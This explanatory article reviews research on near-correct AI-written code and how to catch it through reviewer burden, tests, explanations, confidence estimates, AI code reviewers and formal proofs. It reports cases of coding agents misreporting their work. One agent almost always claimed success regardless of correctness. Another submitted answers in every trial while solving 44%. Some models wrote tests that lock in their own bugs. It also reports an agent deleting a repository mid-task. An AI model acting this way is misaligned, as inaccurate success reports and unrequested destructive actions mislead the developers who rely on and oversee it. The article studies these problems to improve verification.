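| Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code with no explanation | 46.4% |
| Failed tests that the contributor hasn't tried to fix | 39.7% |
| No response to earlier review comments | 33.9% |

Such pull requests leave work to others, which the study calls **reviewability debt**. For example, if the contributor doesn't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out its purpose before judging whether the code achieves it. Reviewers return some of this work to the contributor through the conditions they set.

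Passing tests reassured reviewers less about AI-written code than about human-written code, and the gap was largest for changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Once the tests passed, 52.3% of reviewers would probably accept such a change without further explanation if a human wrote it, but only 19.7% would if AI wrote it. This caution makes sense because the tests may not cover behaviour that the change altered by mistake.

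An almost-right change can still meet most of these conditions. A coding agent can write a clear description, split its work into small parts and add tests that repeat its own mistake. It is harder to fake a person who understands the change and will answer for it later. The conditions make a change easier to review but don't guarantee that it is right.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

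The disclosure figure may be too high, because Hora and Robbes list the software project Electron as requiring disclosure, though its policy only encourages it. Other policies differ widely. The database project ClickHouse tells contributors that they don't have to disclose AI use, while Ghostty, a program for typing commands, requires a person to fully understand all the code. Under a rule like Ghostty's, contributors are expected to do some of the checking themselves, beyond letting the reviewer know where the code came from.

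### Newcomers whose careful work looks careless

A newcomer may use AI, understand the result and test it thoroughly, yet submit something that looks much like unchecked output. Reviewers have no track record to judge the newcomer by, so careful newcomers face extra scrutiny because of other people's careless submissions.

In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 71% said they were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites, without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to share the reviewing among more people by rotating reviewers or inviting community members to help. Closing submissions takes little effort, but it may also reject the rough first attempts through which people learn.

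A project may not notice this loss for years. Earlier research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code now, but some of them might have become its next maintainers. In another cited study, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests had not been accepted said this had discouraged them.

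When Reddit's open-source community restricted AI-generated projects in October 2026, Smith (2026) warned in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* that broad bans could also exclude legitimate developers.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 55.6% of the reviewers surveyed said that if a newcomer's pull request appeared to be unmodified AI output, they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Only 12.6% would close it for that reason. Yet a study of 281 project policies found that aggressively closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. Survey respondents may describe themselves as more patient than they are, or maintainers with heavy workloads may feel they have no choice.

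Newcomers don't need a reputation to persuade reviewers. A professional response to feedback was highly influential for 82.4% of respondents, and evidence of testing for 81.2%, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. But newcomers get no chance to respond to feedback if maintainers close their pull requests unread.

Asking contributors to explain their changes is one way to tell careful newcomers from careless ones. If each explanation takes ten minutes, someone with one pull request spends ten minutes, while someone with 50 spends more than eight hours. Maintainers still have to read the explanations, and the method will work less well if agents learn to write convincing ones.

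Even newcomers who get a review may learn less from it. Maintainers quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that reviewers used to be able to tell from a contributor's mistakes what the person had misunderstood, and then help. AI-written code can hide those misunderstandings. Some respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unmodified AI output, though one still helped newcomers who first showed that they understood the change.

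According to the study, stricter treatment can be fair if contributors learn what is missing and can have their work reconsidered. By that standard, closing a pull request with a promise to reopen it once the contributor adds a test is fairer than closing it because it looks AI-written. The maintainer also doesn't have to guess whether AI wrote the code.

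## How to make wrong answers cheaper to find

Developers can lose less time to almost-right answers by checking faster, using checks that are more likely to find the error, or getting the tool to fail in obvious ways. Most of the remedies below do one or two of these things, and all of them let some errors through.

### Tests, type checks and runnable examples

A test turns a hidden error into an obvious failure if it uses an input for which the error matters. The faulty median function from the first section takes the higher of the two middle values in an even-length list, so one line exposes it:

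```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

The function returns 3, so the test fails. The choice of numbers matters, because the function gets `[1, 2, 2, 5]` right.

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, as often happens in data analysis, a programmer can still test whether two answers relate as they should. For example, changing the sign of every number in a list should only change the sign of its median. The faulty function returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` but -2 for `[-1, -2, -3, -4]`, so it must be wrong for at least one of these lists.

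A type checker reads code without running it and reports values of the wrong kind. It takes seconds and can flag an invented function such as `statistics.middle` even in code that rarely runs. But it would accept the faulty median function, because 3 and 2.5 are both numbers. Most errors it catches would otherwise cause a crash, though it may catch them months earlier.

Runnable examples make answers faster to check. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which continuously showing a program's values made AI-written code easier to validate. A programmer who sees a 3 appear next to `[1, 2, 3, 4]` doesn't have to work out what the code does.

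Tests work best when they are written before the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write short Python programs and kept the ones that ran but gave wrong results. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, so the remaining faults were fairly well hidden. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote from the task description alone caught about 25%.

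Seeing the code seems to have led the models to test what it did instead of what it should do. Models that saw both the code and the description caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone. Asking them to reason step by step or double-check their tests did not close the gap with models that saw only the description, and neither did writing more tests. When asked to double-check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

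Other studies found the same problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a comparison that was always false because the two values were different kinds of text object. The model treated this result as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

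Even the better method in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment missed three quarters of the faults. The models were mostly small, and stronger ones may do better, but a person should still read the most important tests, even though people miss errors too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written statements about what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Concrete inputs and outputs, such as `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and 2.5, are probably easier to judge than general statements, though the experiment did not compare the two.

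### Small changes with a stated purpose

Small changes take less time to read and are easier to diagnose. Suppose a report goes wrong after an agent has made 16 separate changes. A programmer can test the version from halfway through, see which half introduced the fault, and repeat, finding the faulty change in four tests. If the agent had submitted everything as one change, the programmer would have to search all of it.

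The reviewer can compare the code with its stated purpose. "Add median function" is little help, but "return the median, using the mean of the two middle values for even-length lists" shows almost exactly what to test. The person who wants the change should write the purpose where possible, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably write a purpose that reflects the misunderstanding.

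The evidence that small changes help is mostly indirect. Programmers in *Expectation vs. Experience* had trouble reading and debugging Copilot's suggestions, particularly long ones, and Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when code was complex. Neither study compared one large change with the same work split into parts. Splitting work can also hide errors caused by how the parts interact. If one change starts recording missing salaries as zero and another calculates the median salary, each may look correct to a reviewer who doesn't see the other.

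### Explanations that the reader can verify

An explanation helps when it is easier to check than the answer itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify what the AI recommends. For example, following a route someone has drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

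| Kind of explanation | Results listed | Person and AI together did better |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the reader verify the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Does not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, even when they saw only its answer and confidence, with no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

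When an AI writes a function to compute a median, an explanation such as "this sorts the list and returns the middle value" mostly gives the developer more to read. "For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` this returns 3" is more useful, because anyone who knows what a median is can see the error. An example like this can show that code is wrong, but not that it is right for every input.

In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, ordinary comments describing the AI-written statements did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Programmers made worse judgements with poor comments than with accurate ones, and those shown poor comments were more confident than those shown no comment.

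Explanations can also increase trust without making a review faster. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 34 participants reviewed real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the AI most when it added detailed notes to the code, but the amount of explanation had no significant effect on review time. The study measured whether participants agreed with the AI but didn't measure whether they were right to agree.

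Checking works better when people can compare an answer with its source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents. Showing them either the relevant passages or an AI explanation made checking more efficient without making it less accurate. But people relied on the answers more when they saw the explanation and less when they saw the passages. An agent could similarly quote the sentence of the request that each part of its code is meant to satisfy. Developers would still have to read those quotes, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people actively inspect the evidence that comes with an AI answer.

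### Models that state their doubts

A warning such as "I'm not sure this is right" alerts the developer to an error that would otherwise be hidden. If the model gave no answer whenever it would have been wrong, the developer could use its other answers without checking them carefully. In the earlier time estimate, this would cut the average from 38.5 minutes to 25.

Developers can use a model's stated confidence to find wrong answers, but how well this works depends on how closely low confidence matches the model's errors. A model is **calibrated** if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To guide checking, the confidence also has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence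 doesn't help the developer decide which answers to check.

Coding agents have done poorly on both counts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent running the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate | Chance of rating a correct patch above a wrong one |
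|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. A developer could correct the averages by keeping a record of how often the model was right, but the corrected numbers would still rank the patches almost at random.

Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut the share of wrong patches they rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45%. In one case, an agent gave an 85% chance of being correct to a patch that added a field to a list of data to fetch. An agent asked to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the field out of the result, and gave the patch 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex gave lower estimates to correct and wrong patches alike, so its estimates distinguished them no better than before. Looking for bugs also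 raised the cost per patch from 23 cents to 52 cents.

These models are older than today's best, and results vary by task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but more useful for ranking their work.

Agents may be overconfident partly because they get clear feedback about crashes and little about anything else. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working with business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. In one case it assumed without evidence that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and wrote working code on that basis.

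#### Marking the doubtful parts

A tool can also mark the parts of its code that are most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of choosing what to mark. The first marked words and symbols the model had given a low probability. The second marked those that people were most likely to change, based on edits six earlier participants had made to the same code. Thirty programmers each repaired three faulty programs from OpenAI's Codex, with up to ten minutes for each.

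| | No marking | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Marking low-probability code brought no benefit. A model may give a variable name a low probability because many other names would do as well. Marking likely edits made people significantly faster than marking low-probability code, but it was less certain that it made them faster than no marking. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The researchers knew what edits other people had made to the same programs, whereas a real tool would have to predict them. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) works towards such predictions for individual lines.

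Marks can mislead people too. One of the programs added an unwanted zero to every answer, and the likely-edit method marked only that zero. Deleting it made all the tests pass, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

#### Naming gaps, asking and declining

An agent can often help more by describing what it hasn't tested than by estimating the probability that its answer is right. If it reports that it tested only odd-length lists, the developer knows to try even-length lists next. The developer's software should generate this report from a record of the tests that ran, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

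An agent's questions help most when the request leaves something out. Asking whether a zero in the salary file means "not yet entered" can prevent an error that testing against the written request would not reveal. But each question interrupts someone, and an agent that asks about every detail makes as much work for the developer as if it had not asked at all.

Agents may fail to decline when they should. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. But if a model declined too readily, developers would lose many answers that were correct or easy to repair.

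### AI reviewers

A second AI can review every change at little cost, but it may fail to flag many that are almost right. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers first labelled a patch wrong if it failed the stronger tests by Yu and colleagues, which gave 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones. After the reviews, they checked every label against written rules and changed 11. They relabelled eight patches as correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail the request had not specified. They relabelled three as wrong because those patches mishandled an input the tests didn't include. That left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

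Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models had the original request and could run code, but did not have the stronger tests or the official fix.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
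| Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. Haiku at high effort came close to Opus at medium for about 8% of the cost, but the sample is too small to show whether they are equally good. In the table, 15 unusable replies from Sonnet and Haiku count as rejections.

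The detection rates may be too low because some of the "wrong" patches may be acceptable. An AI judged that for 32 of the 55 patches, the request didn't require the behaviour checked by the failing test. Of the six patches where the request clearly did require it, Opus at medium or high effort caught five. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer clear for any model.

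The reviewers' comments were also more informative than their verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect, so a person who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings.

An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. It also judged the 32 doubtful patches, and no person checked those judgements. The three human authors reviewed the analysis and text, but two of them are involved with Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI review. The authors registered the plan for Opus in advance and published most of the data, which makes the main counts easier to trust than the later interpretations. All the patches come from one well-known project, and Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory, so results on private code could differ.

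#### The cost of false alarms

Every false alarm takes someone's time, and a larger share of alarms are false when the code is better. The table applies the rates for Opus at medium effort to 1,000 patches, assuming a person spends 15 minutes on each rejection. The first column uses the share of test-passing Django patches that fail the stronger tests, about 17%. The second column is for a hypothetical coding agent that is much better.

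| | 167 wrong patches | 20 wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches rejected | 88 | 11 |
| Correct patches rejected | 48 | 56 |
| Share of rejections that are false alarms | 35% | 84% |
| Human time per error found | 23 minutes | 95 minutes |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but each error it finds takes about four times as much human time in the second. People who keep finding false alarms may also start to ignore the real ones. These figures are rough because Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Some false alarms were still useful, since 18 of the 27 across all models and settings pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had.

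*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), by Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, studied review agents in real projects. Among AI-written pull requests that received comments but no formal decision, projects merged 45% of those with comments only from review agents and 68% of those with comments only from people. The researchers then examined the 98 closed pull requests that had comments only from agents. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem.

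This doesn't show that poor comments caused the rejections, because people may have ignored the weakest pull requests and left only the agents to comment on them. The researchers also used keywords to find important comments, and that method can miss useful ones. But they cite a larger study in which developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from agents, depending on the agent. The data predate the latest models.

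#### Errors shared by writer and reviewer

A second reviewer adds less if it misses the same errors as the first. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their misses had been independent. Some patches may have been hard to judge, or not actually wrong, but a team that assumed the two reviews were independent would have been too confident in them.

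An agent and its reviewer can share errors even if their models come from different companies. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any code existed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

#### When agents should check their work

Even so, a separate reviewer seems to work better than telling an agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. Agents ran a recognisable check after only 6–14% of their editing steps. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks.

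| When the check happens | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request to recheck at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model, then revision | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate reviewer could run its own checks, and in two of the four designs it also saw a record of the writer's steps. Separate review raised costs by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Requiring an agent to check its work again before finishing raised costs by about 50–75%. The results varied between models, and checking sometimes did harm. In one task, an agent deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, lost a necessary setting and failed. A task counted as solved if the agent's work passed the benchmark's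 tests, so the gains don't show how many near-correct answers the reviewers caught.

Checking can also be selective. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score each action an agent proposes, and requests alternatives only when the score is low. With the coding model MiniMax-M2.7, the small model intervened in 3.4% of steps. This raised the share of solved tasks modestly, from 75.5% to 77.2%, and increased the cost by 9%, not counting the cost of running the small model. Having MiniMax compare alternatives at every step more than tripled the cost and brought no improvement.

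### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody chose to test. Someone writes a **specification**, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code always does it. An AI can write the proof without anyone having to trust it, because a proof checker mechanically verifies each step and rejects any that are invalid.

People still have to make sure that the specification says what they want. Here is a reasonable-sounding one for a median function that takes any non-empty list:

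*At least half the numbers in the list are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller.*

The faulty median function meets this specification. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3. Three of the four numbers are no larger than 3, and two are no smaller. The function also meets the specification for every other non-empty list, so a proof checker would accept a valid proof that it is "correct". The specification needs another line requiring the result for an even-length list to be the mean of the two middle values.

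A short specification can still save a lot of checking if it replaces hundreds of lines of complicated code. But when programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment judged statements of the kind that make up a specification, they misjudged about half of the incorrect ones. A proof also doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out, such as speed, and qualities like a web page's ease of use are hard to specify.

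### Which remedy suits which task

Jarmak recommends giving each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For example, a type checker should look for invented functions so that reviewers can spend their time checking whether the code does what the team needs. The table applies this idea to some common tasks.

| Task | Most useful remedy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation with known answers | Tests written from the requirement before the code | Inputs that nobody thought of |
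| Data analysis with an unknown answer | Small runnable examples and tests of how results relate | Errors in the data or the question |
| A vague request | Questions from the agent before it writes code | Assumptions that nobody notices |
| A change to a large, old project | Small changes, the full test suite, a separate AI reviewer and someone who knows the project | Rules that nobody wrote down |
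| A chart for an internal meeting | A look at the result | Small errors, which may not matter |
| A small component where any error is serious, such as a password check | Formal proof, with an expert review of the specification | Requirements missing from the specification |

Beginners have fewer options, because they may not be able to judge the code, the explanation or the specification. They can still check a few examples by hand. Someone who can't read Python but knows what a median is can ask what the code returns for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and see that an answer of 3 is wrong.
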